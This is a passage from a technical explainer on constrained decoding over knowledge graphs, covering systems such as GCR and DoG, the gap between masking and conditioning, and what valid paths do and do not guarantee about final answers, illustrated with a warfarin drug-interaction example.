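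DoG combines the two designs, because the model also reads the graph in its prompt. For Freebase questions, Li and colleagues cut the graph to about 120 triples, mostly by choosing those most similar to the question. They gave the models three worked examples instead of training them further. They also compared prompting with and without the mask on 2WikiMultihop, a set of multi-hop questions. The mask eliminated triples that were absent from the graph or disconnected from the earlier steps, which made up 11% to 20% of the triples that three models wrote without it.

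With the mask on, accuracy usually fell when Li and colleagues showed a model only the currently allowed triples instead of the whole graph. For Qwen 2.5 on CWQ, it fell from 73.7% to 68.5%. They suggest that seeing the whole graph helps a model plan its early steps. The mask only checks whether the next token can lead to a valid triple, not where that triple leads.

Masks can also enforce other rules. Liu and colleagues mention OntGQA, which uses the types and relations that an ontology permits. This kind of constraint is looser than a list of paths because it also allows well-formed triples that the graph doesn't contain.

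### Why masking each step changes the odds

Ideally, a constraint would remove the invalid outputs without changing the ratio of probabilities between any two valid ones. *AdapTrack* (2025) states this as a formal goal. One way to achieve it is to let the model write freely and discard every output that isn't in the graph. Statisticians call this conditioning on the valid set, and it gives a different distribution from masking invalid tokens at each step.

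An example without nystatin shows why. The model begins with miconazole with probability 0.6 and fluconazole with probability 0.4. After miconazole, it gives 0.9 to "interacts with warfarin" and 0.1 to "treats oral thrush". After fluconazole, it gives 0.8 to "interacts with warfarin", 0.1 to "treats oral thrush" and 0.1 to a side effect that the graph doesn't list. Paths that begin with miconazole are therefore valid 10% of the time, compared with 90% for paths that begin with fluconazole.

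| Path | Model's own probability | Masked and renormalised at each step | Conditioned on the valid set |
|---|---|---|---|
| miconazole → treats → oral thrush | 0.06 | 0.60 | 0.14 |
| fluconazole → interacts with → warfarin | 0.32 | 0.36 | 0.76 |
| fluconazole → treats → oral thrush | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.10 |
| Total | 0.42 | 1 | 1 |

At the first token, the mask removes nothing because the graph has valid paths for both drugs, so miconazole keeps its probability of 0.6. The mask blocks the model's most likely continuation only at the next step, after the software has committed to miconazole. All of the 0.6 then goes to "treats oral thrush", a path to which the model gave a probability of 0.06. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (2024) describes the same effect in general terms: masking commits to a beginning even when its most likely endings are errors, and so amplifies improbable outputs.

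Conditioning, by contrast, takes the later losses into account from the start. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, give the exact rule. If $c(w_{1:i})$ is the probability that the model, left to itself, would complete the beginning $w_{1:i}$ validly, the next token should have the probability

$$Q(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1}) = \frac{P(w_i \mid w_{1:i-1})\; c(w_{1:i})}{\sum_{w'} P(w' \mid w_{1:i-1})\; c(w_{1:i-1}, w')}$$

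For miconazole as the first word, this is

$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.1}{0.6 \times 0.1 + 0.4 \times 0.9} = \frac{0.06}{0.42} \approx 0.14$$

The mask in effect sets $c$ to 1 whenever a valid ending exists, however improbable that ending is. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) proves that masking and conditioning agree at a step only if $c$ is the same for every allowed token.

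Conditioning restores the model's relative probabilities for the paths in the graph, but it doesn't make the result medically correct, because the graph still has no path from miconazole to warfarin.

Park and colleagues show the effect with a real model. They asked Mixtral for a string of 0s and 1s ending in 1, which it produced about 90% of the time. They then imposed a grammar, a set of rules for valid strings, that allowed only 00000 and any five-digit string beginning with 1. Under the mask, every string was valid, but only 30% ended in 1. About half began with 0 and so had to be 00000, the only valid string that starts that way.

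The gap between masking and conditioning can be large even for short lists. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on sets of 3 to 24 valid strings in JSON, a common data format. They measured the gap as total variation distance, the largest difference in probability that two distributions give to any group of outputs. It ranged from 0.17 to 0.68. In the drug example it is 0.46, the difference between miconazole's 0.60 and 0.14.

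### What GCR and DoG compute

GCR's formula multiplies the model's own probabilities by 1 or 0 and does not renormalise. For the paths in the drug example, it gives the first column of numbers in the table, which adds up to 0.42. Dividing each number by 0.42 would give the conditioned probabilities. This would not change the order of the paths, so GCR's formula already ranks them correctly, with the fluconazole interaction first.

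The search can still discard the more probable output too early. A beam search that kept only one partial output would choose miconazole at the first token, since 0.6 is more than 0.4, and could not return to fluconazole. With two beams, it would keep both drugs and rank the fluconazole interaction first at the next step. GCR's ten beams reduce the risk of this error but don't eliminate it.

*Constrained Auto-Regressive Decoding Constrains Generative Retrieval* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines this problem for models that retrieve documents by generating their identifiers. It proves that beam search can find the best identifier and still miss many of the other good ones, even if the model's probabilities are perfect. Beam search scores the beginning of an identifier by the combined probability of everything that could follow it, so it can drop a good identifier when few other good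 ones share its beginning. The same risk applies to a question with several correct answers, like the warfarin question.

DoG's formula is the masked softmax, which renormalises at every token. On the drug example, it gives the second column of numbers, with the miconazole path first. If a beam search uses these renormalised probabilities as its scores, keeping more beams won't correct the order. (The same would be true of a version of GCR whose code renormalised before ranking, whatever the formula says.)

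Both systems have features that should reduce the distortion, though neither paper measures it. DoG's prompt contains the graph, so the model writes valid triples most of the time even without a mask, and few beginnings lose 90% of their probability as miconazole does. Wu and colleagues point out that masking and conditioning would give the same result if the model had learned its probabilities from the same closed set that the constraint enforces. GCR comes close to this on Freebase, because its small model was trained on Freebase paths, but less close on a new graph.

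### Ways to correct the odds

The simplest correction is rejection sampling, which lets the model write without a mask and starts again whenever the output is invalid. In the drug example, 42% of attempts would succeed, so it would take about 2.4 attempts on average. With thousands of entity names to spell exactly, the success rate could be close to zero.

Park and colleagues' method, ASAp, uses earlier outputs to adjust $c$. It starts as plain masking, with $c$ set to 1 for both drugs. If the first output begins with miconazole, the mask removes 90% of the probability after that word, so the software lowers miconazole's $c$ to 0.1. On the next attempt, miconazole has a probability of $0.06 / (0.06 + 0.4)$, or 0.13. Once an output has begun with fluconazole, the software lowers fluconazole's $c$ to 0.9, and miconazole's probability settles at the correct 0.14.

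Two outputs are enough here because the example is tiny. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge. Its first output is no better than plain masking, which is a serious drawback for a system that answers each question once. The paper instead proposes Markov chain Monte Carlo, which produces a series of valid outputs whose distribution gradually approaches the conditioned one.

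Two papers from 2026 present methods that do more of the computation before generation starts. *The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,000 unconstrained outputs for each grammar and uses them to train a small program to estimate $c$. The program's inputs are the candidate token and the current position in the grammar, which the masking software already tracks. On grammars for logical formulas and database queries, this method brought the output four to five times closer to the conditioned distribution than masking did, measured by KL divergence. It took at most 1.25 times as long as masking, whereas ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

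Nie and colleagues compute $c$ exactly when the valid outputs form a finite list. They start at the ends of the trie, where $c$ is 1, and work back to the beginning. At each point, they multiply each allowed next token's probability by its $c$ and add the results. The exact calculation removed the distortion for lists of up to 2,000 strings. For grammars in general, it is at least as hard as counting every valid string. An estimate that looked only one token ahead took less computation. It reduced the distortion for strings of nested brackets but increased it for some JSON formats.

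GCR's paths form a finite list, so the exact method would apply to them. But it requires the model's probabilities at every point in the trie, and multiplying those along each path is already enough to rank all the paths. This may be practical for a few hundred paths, where it would remove the need for beam search, but it would be slow for hundreds of thousands.

*GrammarRL* (2026) instead trains the model with the mask in place. Training adjusts the model's probabilities using a reward for each complete output, so the model can learn to avoid beginnings that lead to poor valid endings. The aim is better outputs rather than matching the original model's probabilities, although a penalty keeps the new model close to the old one.

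### The cost of a larger trie

The number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of hops. If each entity has 50 outgoing links, there are 50 paths of one hop, 2,500 of two and 125,000 of three. Luo and colleagues measured much slower growth in trie size on WebQSP, where the average trie took up 0.4 megabytes for one hop, 0.5 for two and 2.5 for three. But they had cut Freebase down to the neighbourhoods of the test questions, and a full graph would probably produce larger tries.

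Building a two-hop trie took about 0.28 seconds per question. Searching the graph took 0.01 seconds of this, splitting the paths into tokens took 0.12, and assembling the trie took 0.10. Software can build tries for popular entities in advance. In total, GCR took 3.6 seconds per question, compared with 2.6 for RoG and 16.1 for Think-on-Graph. Using 20 beams instead of one raised the time from 1.4 to 7.8 seconds.

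Luo and colleagues suggest shrinking the trie by first using a retriever such as RoG or GNN-RAG to choose the paths. The model would then be unable to write any path that the retriever missed.

DoG has different drawbacks. Its prompt must include the graph as well as the examples. Li and colleagues also report that DoG runs more slowly than the same prompt without a mask, because the software updates the allowed set after every triple.

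Applying the mask also takes some computation at every token. *GRAFT* (2026), which describes a system for finding scientific papers, uses 50 beams and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, so each step needs a mask with 6.4 million entries even if the trie allows only a few tokens. The trie lookups take negligible time compared with running the model, but they can still stall the hardware if they run on a separate processor. *Vectorizing the Trie* (2026) replaces them with a table on the same chip as the model.

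### Names, spellings and codes

A mask compares text, so how names are written in the graph matters. Some Freebase entities have only a code instead of a readable name. Freebase uses such entities to connect the parts of a fact that has more than two, such as a person, a post and a place. A language model has little basis for preferring one code over another. One of GCR's wrong answers came from a path about the Australian politician Anna Bligh that passed through an entity called "m.0cr320w". Li and colleagues removed such entities from DoG's graph by merging the relations on either side of them.

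The same name can also be written as different sequences of tokens. A tokeniser might have a single token for "warfarin" as well as the pieces "war" and "farin". If the trie contains only the pieces, the mask blocks the single token, and the model has to write the name as a sequence it may rarely have seen in training. *Guiding LLMs The Right Way* (2024) found that mismatches between tokens and the units of a constraint can significantly reduce accuracy.

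One solution is to build the trie from characters. In *Trie Automata for Constrained Decoding over Large Finite Sets*, Xu and Bouyarmane (2026) work out in advance which tokens fit at each point, including tokens that cover several characters. If the list contains "medical_billing" and "medical_coding", the token "medical" is valid at the start and "_bill" is valid after it. The model cannot use a token that runs past the end of a name. If one name is the beginning of another, as with "warfarin" and "warfarin sodium", the trie must let the model either stop or continue after "warfarin". Their software prepared lists of 10,000 strings in under a tenth of a second.

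### What commercial interfaces allow

To apply a mask, software must be able to change the model's scores before the model picks a token. *Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) noted that OpenAI's interface did not then give access to the full set of probabilities, so outsiders could not use the method with OpenAI's models. GCR avoids this problem by applying the mask to a small model that the user runs and using the commercial model only to read the results.

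The major providers now offer constrained generation as a service. A developer supplies a schema, which can include a list of permitted strings, and the provider's software applies the mask. Xu and Bouyarmane report limits on these lists, based on the providers' documents from 2024 and 2025, but the limits may have changed since. OpenAI allowed up to 1,000 values, and Google's Gemini failed at about 120. Anthropic stopped processing a schema after 180 seconds, and Xu and Bouyarmane estimate that a list of a few hundred values would reach that limit.

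A developer could put whole paths on such a list to reproduce GCR's mask for a small graph. The four paths in the warfarin example would fit easily, but with 50 links per entity, the 2,550 paths of one or two hops would exceed all of these limits. DoG is harder to reproduce because its allowed set changes after each triple, so a developer would have to send a new request with an updated list each time. For larger graphs, or for control over the beam search, the practical choice is a model that developers can run themselves.

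## What the limit guarantees, from a valid path to the final answer

The mask limits GCR to writing paths that are in the graph, but such a path may not lead to a true answer to the user's question.

### Four properties to keep apart

Path validity means that every triple in a path is in the graph. A path is relevant if it bears on the question, and it supports an answer if the answer follows from it. Whether the answer is true is a further matter. The warfarin question gives examples of how these properties come apart:

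| Path | Answer | Valid path? | Relevant path? | Answer supported? | Answer true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| fluconazole → interacts with → warfarin | Fluconazole interacts with warfarin | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| fluconazole → interacts with → warfarin | Only fluconazole interacts with warfarin | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| miconazole → treats → oral thrush | Miconazole interacts with warfarin | Yes | No | No | Yes |
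| nystatin → treats → oral thrush | Nystatin interacts with warfarin | Yes | No | No | No known interaction |
| miconazole → interacts with → warfarin | Miconazole interacts with warfarin | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The mask allows the first four paths and excludes the last, which would have supported a true and important warning. The second row is the most worrying because a reader who checks its path against the graph will find nothing wrong. The error is the word "only" in the answer, since a path that establishes one interaction doesn't rule out others.

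An answer is true if every triple in its path is true and the answer follows from them. The mask ensures only that the triples are in the graph. Whether they are true depends on the people or software that built the graph, and whether the answer follows depends on the model that writes it.

The claim that GCR reasons with "zero hallucination" concerns the validity of its paths, not its final answers. Luo and colleagues define the term to mean that the generated paths are fully grounded in the graph. They justify this definition by noting that facts in knowledge graphs "are usually verified".

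GCR generates both its proposed answers and its final answer without the mask. The general model that produces the final answer can therefore name an entity that is not in any of the ten paths, or not in any of the graph's triples.

### What the mask changed on WebQSP and CWQ

Luo and colleagues ran GCR with and without the mask, measuring Hit and the share of correctly answered questions whose path was in the graph. With the mask, that share was 100% on both WebQSP and CWQ. The mask allows no other result, so the figure confirms that the software works but is little evidence about the model. Without the mask, both measures fell markedly on WebQSP. On CWQ, the share fell to 48.1%, while Hit barely changed.

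On CWQ, the model answered about as many questions correctly without the mask as with it, but without the mask, more than half of its correct answers came with a path that wasn't in the graph. For example, when asked about JaMarcus Russell's home town without the mask, the model wrote a path giving his place of birth as Tampa, then contradicted it with the correct answer, "Mobile, Alabama". With the mask, both the path and the answer gave Mobile.

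The answer "Mobile, Alabama" can't have come from a path that ended in Tampa, so it probably came from parametric knowledge. In the masked version too, a model that already knows the answer could write it after a valid path without relying on it, and the output would look the same as if it had used the path. A valid path therefore makes a correct answer easier to check, but it doesn't establish how the model reached it.

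In another case, the model without the mask did follow its path, but the path was false. Asked for Niall Ferguson's wife, it invented a daughter, gave her a mother called Alyssa Mastromonaco, and named Mastromonaco as the wife. The mask prevented GCR from inventing a daughter, and it reached the correct answer, Ayaan Hirsi Ali, through Ferguson's son Thomas. This path still doesn't fully support the answer, because having a child together doesn't make two people married. The same chain of relations would give a wrong answer for a divorced couple.

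The figure of 48.1% is not the share of true paths, because a path missing from Freebase may still be true. The measure also leaves out wrong answers, which GCR still gave with the mask on. When ChatGPT wrote the final answers, GCR named no correct answer for 27% of the CWQ questions, although every path was valid.

In another test, Luo and colleagues removed the general model and scored the small model's proposed answers directly, which comes closer to measuring how often a valid path leads to a wrong answer.

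| What they scored | WebQSP precision | WebQSP recall | CWQ precision | CWQ recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed answers from the small model | 58.0% | 70.1% | 32.8% | 64.3% |
| Final answers from ChatGPT | 80.0% | 76.9% | 61.1% | 66.6% |

On CWQ, about two in three proposed answers were wrong, though each followed a valid path. ChatGPT then removed many of the wrong ones without losing recall. This final step is unconstrained, so it can introduce an unsupported claim, but it also does much of the choosing among answers. Extending the mask to this step would mean giving up that selection or finding another way to do it.

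### Valid paths that don't help

Without training, GCR's small model chose paths so badly that Hit on WebQSP was 28, compared with 93 after training. ChatGPT, which wrote the final answers, scored more than twice as high without a graph as it did when given ten valid but badly chosen paths.

A larger model did not solve the problem. The untrained 70-billion-parameter version reached 39, and adding worked examples to its prompt raised this to 41. A half-billion-parameter model reached 87 after training on Freebase paths. All these models used the same mask, so the differences come from how well they chose among the allowed paths.

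Luo and colleagues also gave ChatGPT every path of up to two hops, instead of ten selected by the small model, and left it to choose among them. F1 fell from 73.2 to 52.9 on WebQSP and from 60.9 to 37.5 on CWQ. These paths were all valid too, and they included the useful ones whenever the answer lay within two hops.

Some systems add a statistical check. Conformal Path Reasoning, which Liu and colleagues mention, uses test questions to calibrate how many paths to return. Such methods can guarantee that the returned set contains a suitable path with a chosen probability, provided that new questions are drawn from the same mix as the test questions. The guarantee applies to the set as a whole, so a reader still has to find the right path in it. Liu and colleagues treat whether a path fits the intended question as a separate requirement from this check, path validity and type rules.

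### What happens when the graph contradicts the model

Changing the facts in a model's paths can test whether the model uses them. If the answer changes to match, the model is following the graph; otherwise, it is probably answering from memory. Dell'Oro's 2026 master's thesis, *Measuring Contextual Adherence in LLM-based Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs*, applied this test to GCR and to RoG, the system that plans a chain of relations and retrieves the matching paths. For each of 1,462 WebQSP questions, Dell'Oro replaced the correct answers throughout the question's own small graph.

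The thesis used four degrees of alteration. Slight changes substituted something of the same kind, such as another name from the same country and period. Significant changes were less similar to the original, comical changes were absurd, and the fourth degree replaced names with meaningless eight-character strings. For the 43 questions about years or numbers, the fourth degree used the same large shifts as the comical changes. The table shows the share of final answers from GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, that matched the graph. The sample names come from the instructions for making the changes.

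| Version of the graph | Replacement for "Benjamin Franklin" | GCR | RoG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 87% | 80% |
| Slight | Thomas Washington | 64% | 50% |
| Significant | Yi Zhou | 52% | 39% |
| Comical | Benjamjam Franklerford | 63% | 42% |
| Meaningless | A string of eight characters | 24% | 7% |

All 14,620 of GCR's paths on each version existed in the graph, while 16% of RoG's 4,340 paths did not. But GCR's valid paths often led to answers that did not match the graph. On the slightly altered version, more than a third of its answers did not match. On the version with meaningless strings, three quarters did not match, and 21% of all answers gave the original, real-world answer that Dell'Oro had removed.

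The prompt for the final step told the model to base its answer "solely on the reasoning paths" and warned that the answer might seem incorrect or incomprehensible.

Most of the failures happened in that final step. With slight alterations, GCR produced at least one correct path for 91% of the questions, where "correct" means that the path contained a shortest route from the question's entity to an answer. When a correct path was present, the final answer matched the graph 70% of the time. The earlier formula for accuracy works here, with matching the graph in place of being correct:

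$$0.91 \times 0.70 \approx 0.64$$

This accounts for nearly all the matching answers. If GCR had found a correct path for every question and the final model had used them equally well, the share would have risen only from 64% to 70%. With meaningless strings, it would have risen from 24% to 28%. Better path generation would therefore help little, because the final model would still fail to use paths it already has.

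Replacing entity names with meaningless strings lowered GCR's share of correct paths from 67% to 59%, while path validity stayed at 100%. The share probably fell because the small model still ranks the allowed paths by its own probabilities, and a random string is improbable text. RoG's share of correct paths stayed at 49% because its plans contain relations but no entities.

The experiment can't show whether the mask caused GCR's lead over RoG, because the two systems also differed in other ways. GCR supplied ten paths per question and RoG three, although each of RoG's is a plan that can match several chains of entities. A larger share of GCR's paths was correct. GCR's prompt put the instructions after the paths, and RoG's put them before. GCR still leads when only questions with a correct path are counted (70% against 56% with slight alterations), so RoG's missing paths don't explain the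 lead, but any of the other differences might.

Dell'Oro also tested the full GPT-4.1, but on only 86 questions because of the cost. With slight alterations, its answers matched the graph 60% of the time for GCR and 42% for RoG. With meaningless strings, the figures were 41% and 14%. The 95% confidence interval around the 60% runs from 50% to 70%, which is too wide to tell whether the larger model followed slight alterations more or less often than the smaller one. Both models are well behind current ones, for which these rates may not hold.

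Dell'Oro checked by hand 100 answers that the scoring had marked wrong when the model had no graph, and found that 44 were acceptable. For the languages of Jamaica, for example, the scoring had rejected "Patois (Jamaican Creole)". Similar scoring errors probably lower all the percentages in the table, so the drop from 87% to 64% for GCR is more informative than the 64% alone.

These results measure context adherence, not truth. Every altered answer is false, so a model that gave the original answer instead of the graph's was correct. The experiment counts that as a failure because it tests whether the graph controls the answer. In GCR the graph controls the answer only partly, and an answer can depart from a valid path without any warning to the user.

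### Limits at other points

GCR applies its limit early and ends with free text. Other systems apply a limit to a database query, a list of choices, the tools a model can use or the finished text. Each limit gives a different guarantee, which can fail if a model then summarises the result in its own words.

| Where the limit applies | What the software can guarantee | What a free-text summary could undo |
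|---|---|---|
| Running a query | The result is exactly what the database returns for that query | Turn a result listing only fluconazole into "the other two are safe" |
| Choosing from a closed list | The choice is on the list | Name an item that isn't on the list, or invent a reason for the choice |
| Enforcing rules in tools | Every stored fact obeys the rules that the tools check | Misstate a stored value |
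| Checking finished text | Every claim that the checker finds and matches correctly is in the source | Add a new claim after the check |

The guarantee applies to what the user sees only if the software displays the constrained output itself, whether that is the query result, the chosen item, the stored record or the checked text. The software can show a summary beside this output, as long as the user can tell the two apart.

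### Running a query and returning the result

In this design, a language model translates the question into a query and a database produces the answer. The usual query language for knowledge graphs is SPARQL. In simplified form, a query for the warfarin question would be

```
SELECT ?drug WHERE {
  ?drug treats oral_thrush .
  ?drug interacts_with warfarin .
}
```

On the example graph, this query returns fluconazole. The database finds every match, whereas a beam search can miss some, and it can also count results or find the largest. The answer comes directly from the database, without passing through a language model. But if the model leaves the line about warfarin out of the query, the database will return all three drugs, a result that the graph fully supports but that answers a different question.

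Software can apply a mask to the query as a model writes it. *Graph Queries from Natural Language using Constrained Language Models and Visual Editing* (Kantz, Lengauer and colleagues, 2025) does this in two passes. A language model first drafts the query as a small diagram of types and links, some of which may not exist in the ontology. Software then looks up similar types and links in the ontology, and the model rewrites the diagram under a grammar that allows only those. Finally, software reverses any link that points the wrong way and deletes any that still break the ontology's rules.

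The resulting query is always valid but often wrong. On DBpedia, the F1 score for the types in the query was about 0.7, and larger models did only slightly better than small ones. The deletions may cause some of these errors. One of the paper's examples asks for a person and their child who went to the same university. If the software deleted the link between the child and the university, the query would still run but would return parents whose children had studied elsewhere or not at all.

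The second pass usually helped. On queries written by people, it raised the F1 for types from 0.52 to 0.63 when the diagram had three types, but lowered it from 0.90 to 0.69 when it had five. Kantz and colleagues used only 12 such queries, so the drop may be due to chance.

Jiang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Ontology-Guided, Hybrid Prompt Learning for Generalization in Knowledge Graph Question Answering*, measured how such limits affect answers. Their system first writes the outline of a query, with placeholders for entities and relations, then fills them in. Constraints keep the outline grammatical, make each filling match the type of its placeholder, and favour relations found near the question's entities. On WebQSP, the share of questions whose first answer was correct rose from 65.5% to 73.8%, which still left more than a quarter without a correct first answer.

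The question "Who plays Ray Barone?" shows why the rule about nearby relations matters. Freebase has one relation for actors in films and another for actors in television series. Either makes a well-formed query, but the film relation would return nothing because Ray Barone is a television character. Jiang and colleagues use the triples around the character to steer the model to the television relation. This can't help when both relations appear near the entity and only the wording of the question distinguishes them.

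Liu and colleagues report a similar weakness in ChatKBQA, another system that writes queries. In one analysis of its WebQSP errors, the most common problem was a wrong logical structure, such as a missing or misplaced condition. They also point out that an empty result can come from a gap in the graph or a wrong query, or can be the correct answer.

An advantage of a query is that a person can inspect it. Kantz and colleagues display theirs as a diagram that users can edit. In a study with 11 participants, between 73% and 100% completed each of four tasks correctly. But the user still has to notice an error, such as a missing link between the child and the university.

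### Choosing from a closed list

When a question has a fixed set of possible answers, software can discard any output outside that set. *Constraint-Guided Enterprise Data Mapping with Large Language Models* (Monka, Anantharam and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Bosch that matches car records to catalogue entries. The catalogue isn't a knowledge graph, but the method would work equally well on a list of a graph's entities. Hard rules first remove entries with mismatches such as the wrong engine code or engine size. Software ranks the rest, and a language model picks from a shortlist or declines to choose. If the model returns an entry that isn't on the shortlist, the software drops it.

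In a synthetic test with about 12,000 catalogue entries, all selections were valid for all three model sizes, compared with only 9% to 11% without the rules. But on a held-out set of 120 records, the system missed a correct entry for 27% of them, or 23% after some adjustments and a hint from an expert. On real data for seven makes of car, the miss rate averaged 33%, ranging from 14% to 60%.

In one example from the synthetic test, the record describes an Opel Astra with engine code B4D and generation Mk3. Three catalogue entries have names much closer to the record than the correct entry does. Two have a different engine code and one has a different generation, so the rules remove all three. But if the record doesn't give the generation, the generation rule can't apply, and the wrong-generation entry stays on the list as a valid choice.

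The 100% figure also depends on how Monka and colleagues define "valid". If no entry satisfies all the hard rules, the software drops rules in order of priority until at least one entry satisfies the rest, and any entry that does so counts as valid. In the extreme case, the software drops every rule and the whole catalogue becomes valid. The paper reports dropped rules separately, as failures of coverage, so a user has to look there to learn what "valid" means for a given record.

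The model can also return "no confident match", which a mask like GCR's doesn't allow. It gives a reason for its choice, but the software doesn't check that reason, so it can be false even when the chosen entry is on the list.

### Enforcing rules in tools

Language models increasingly act through tools, which are functions that software runs at the model's request. If a graph can be changed only through tools, they can reject any change that breaks its rules. Zhou, Butler and colleagues (2026), in *Ontology-to-tools compilation for executable semantic constraint enforcement in LLM agents*, build such tools automatically from an ontology. A model reads papers about making metal–organic polyhedra, a family of cage-like molecules, and records each recipe in a knowledge graph. To record a temperature, for example, it must call a function that checks the number and unit. If the check fails, the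 function returns an error that explains why, and the model can try again.

The guarantee covers only the form of the facts. If a paper gives 120 °C and the model records 80 °C, the tool stores the false value because the number and unit are both acceptable. The guarantee also depends on the tools' code, which a language model writes from the ontology. A rule that exists only as a comment in the ontology guides the model but isn't enforced.

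On 30 papers, the system reached an overall F1 of 0.826 against records made by hand. For reaction chemicals, precision was 1.000, so every chemical it recorded was correct, but recall was 0.582, so it missed about two in five. A tool that can reject bad entries still gives no error when the model never tries to record a chemical. Zhou and colleagues suggest that inconsistent names in the papers caused many of the omissions.

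Besides blocking bad entries, the error messages improved the recipe steps the model wrote. When Zhou and colleagues switched the messages off, F1 for the steps of each recipe dropped, mainly because recall fell. The model left more steps incomplete or numbered them inconsistently. A mask, in contrast, removes a token without giving the model a reason.

Some tools use a language model to check the result of an action. Liu and colleagues note that in GraSP, a system that checks conditions before and after each action, the model's judgement is sometimes uncertain. Such a check can still catch errors, but it doesn't provide the kind of guarantee that a rule about units does.

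### Checking claims after generation

The remaining option is to let the model write freely and then correct the text. Zhu and Mandivarapu (2024), in *Trustful LLMs*, developed an early version for a Microsoft product assistant. Software extracts triples from the retrieved documents and from the model's answer, then compares them. If the subject of a triple in the answer doesn't appear in the documents, the software deletes the sentence. If the subject appears but the rest of the triple doesn't match, the software replaces the mismatched part with the information in the documents.

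GPT-4 rated from 1 to 5 how well the answers matched the source material. For Phi-3.5-mini, a small Microsoft model, the average rose from 3.72 with retrieval alone to 5.00 with the corrections. The rating for similarity to a reference answer also rose, from 3.49 to 4.52, which suggests that the corrections did more than make the answers repeat their sources.

Still, one of the paper's examples shows how an answer can match its source but fit the question worse. A user asks for the price of Microsoft 365 Business Basic. Retrieval alone gives a good answer of $7.20 a month, or $6 with a yearly commitment. The full system, which combines the corrections with a specially trained model, copies the retrieved text almost word for word, including the price of Business Standard, which the user hadn't asked about.

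Corrections can also remove true statements. Zhu and Mandivarapu acknowledge that text from outside the retrieved documents "may not always be a hallucination", but their product deletes it anyway. In the warfarin question, the same policy would delete or rewrite a correct warning about miconazole because the graph doesn't contain it.

The check also depends on accurate extraction and matching. The software can't check a claim it fails to extract. Because the same product can have several names, Zhu and Mandivarapu's software treats sufficiently similar names as the same, so "M365 Business Basic" matches "Microsoft 365 Business Basic". If the similarity threshold is too loose, Business Basic could also match Business Standard, which costs $15 a month, and the software would replace a correct price with a wrong one.

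## When a true fact is missing from the graph

The example graph has no triple linking miconazole to warfarin, although the two drugs interact dangerously. Constrained and retrieval systems handle this gap differently, and both can mislead.

Suppose a dentist asks a constrained system which of the three thrush drugs interact with warfarin, and the system shows its users only complete paths. If the graph is missing miconazole's interaction with warfarin, the only relevant path the system can display is the one from fluconazole to warfarin. Everything it displays is true, but the dentist may assume the other two drugs are safe with warfarin because no warning appeared, and prescribe miconazole gel.

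A retrieval system may add the miconazole warning from parametric knowledge. It may also add a false warning about nystatin, which would steer the dentist away from the safest choice. Both additions would appear in the same prose as the fluconazole warning, with nothing to show that they came from outside the graph. (GCR as published can do the same, because its final step has no mask.)

### The limit on any rule that uses only the graph

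Li and Song (2026) prove in *Grounding LLM Reasoning under Incomplete Graph Evidence* that no rule relying on the graph alone can reliably keep true additions and reject false ones.

Their proof compares two possible worlds. In the first, miconazole interacts with warfarin, but the people who built the graph overlooked it. In the second, the two drugs don't interact, so there was nothing to record. The graph $R$ contains the same four triples in both worlds. A rule $h$ takes the question $q$, the graph and a claim $\rho$, and returns 1 to keep the claim or 0 to reject it:

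$$h(q, R, \rho) \in \{0, 1\}$$

All three inputs are the same in both worlds, so the rule must make the same decision in both. If it returns 1, it keeps a false claim in the second world, and if it returns 0, it rejects a true claim in the first. Choosing at random doesn't help, because the rule would have to keep the claim with probability 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, but the probability must be the same in both when the inputs are the same.

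A more thorough search of the graph doesn't help either, since the graph doesn't contain the information that separates the two worlds. One possible source of that information is the model's training text, which may include the case reports on miconazole. Those reports would not exist in the second world. A retrieval system can therefore get around the theorem, but only for facts the model has learned. If researchers discovered an interaction after the model was trained, the model could only guess.

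The theorem doesn't show how often each error occurs or which is worse. It also doesn't imply that a system should keep every unsupported interaction. A rule that did so would warn against nystatin and almost every other drug, and users would soon ignore its warnings.

### When a missing triple is evidence

A hard limit is sound if the graph can't be missing a true fact of the relevant kind. Li and Song's example is a relation that someone has certified as complete. They also accept hard limits when the graph covers everything the task requires, when the system can consult an outside authority, or when the limit enforces something other than truth, such as grammar or a safety policy.

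A certificate of completeness must cover the entities, relations and period that the question is about. A hospital's list of the drugs it stocks can meet this standard because the hospital decides what is on the list. If nystatin isn't on today's list, the hospital doesn't stock it.

The hospital can't say the same about interactions unless someone has checked every stocked drug against warfarin. That person could also record the negative results, for example as (nystatin, has no known interaction with, warfarin). The system could then cite those records instead of inferring anything from a gap in the graph.

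### How coverage falls with path length

Without such a certificate, coverage sets a ceiling on what a hard limit can keep. A system that accepts only complete paths can keep a correct answer only if its evidence contains at least one path that supports it. Keeping the answer therefore can't be more likely than having such a path:

$$P(\text{correct answer kept}) \leq P(\text{at least one sufficient path present})$$

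The right-hand side is the coverage. A path can be absent because nobody recorded a fact or because the search didn't retrieve it.

If only one path of $k$ triples supports the answer, and triple $i$ is present with probability $c_i$ independently of the others, the coverage is

$$c_1 \times c_2 \times \dots \times c_k$$

If each triple has a 0.9 probability of being in the graph, a two-triple path is complete with probability 0.81 and a three-triple path with probability 0.73. Questions with several answers have the same problem even when every path is short. A complete answer to the warfarin question needs one triple for fluconazole and one for miconazole, and the chance that the graph contains both is again 0.81. Alternative paths help. If two separate three-triple paths lead to the same answer, the chance that at least one is complete is $1 - 0.27^2$, or about 0.93.

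The earlier accuracy formula shows what parametric knowledge can add. Suppose coverage is 0.73 and the model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has the facts and 20% when it doesn't. A retrieval system would be right on 71% of questions. A system whose final answer must come from a complete path would be right on 66%, because it could never answer correctly without the facts. The retrieval system gains about five correct answers per hundred questions, but if it never declines, it also gives about 22 wrong answers where the facts are missing. The constrained system avoids those wrong answers only if it can decline, because otherwise the mask makes it write some other valid path.

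### Why omissions cluster

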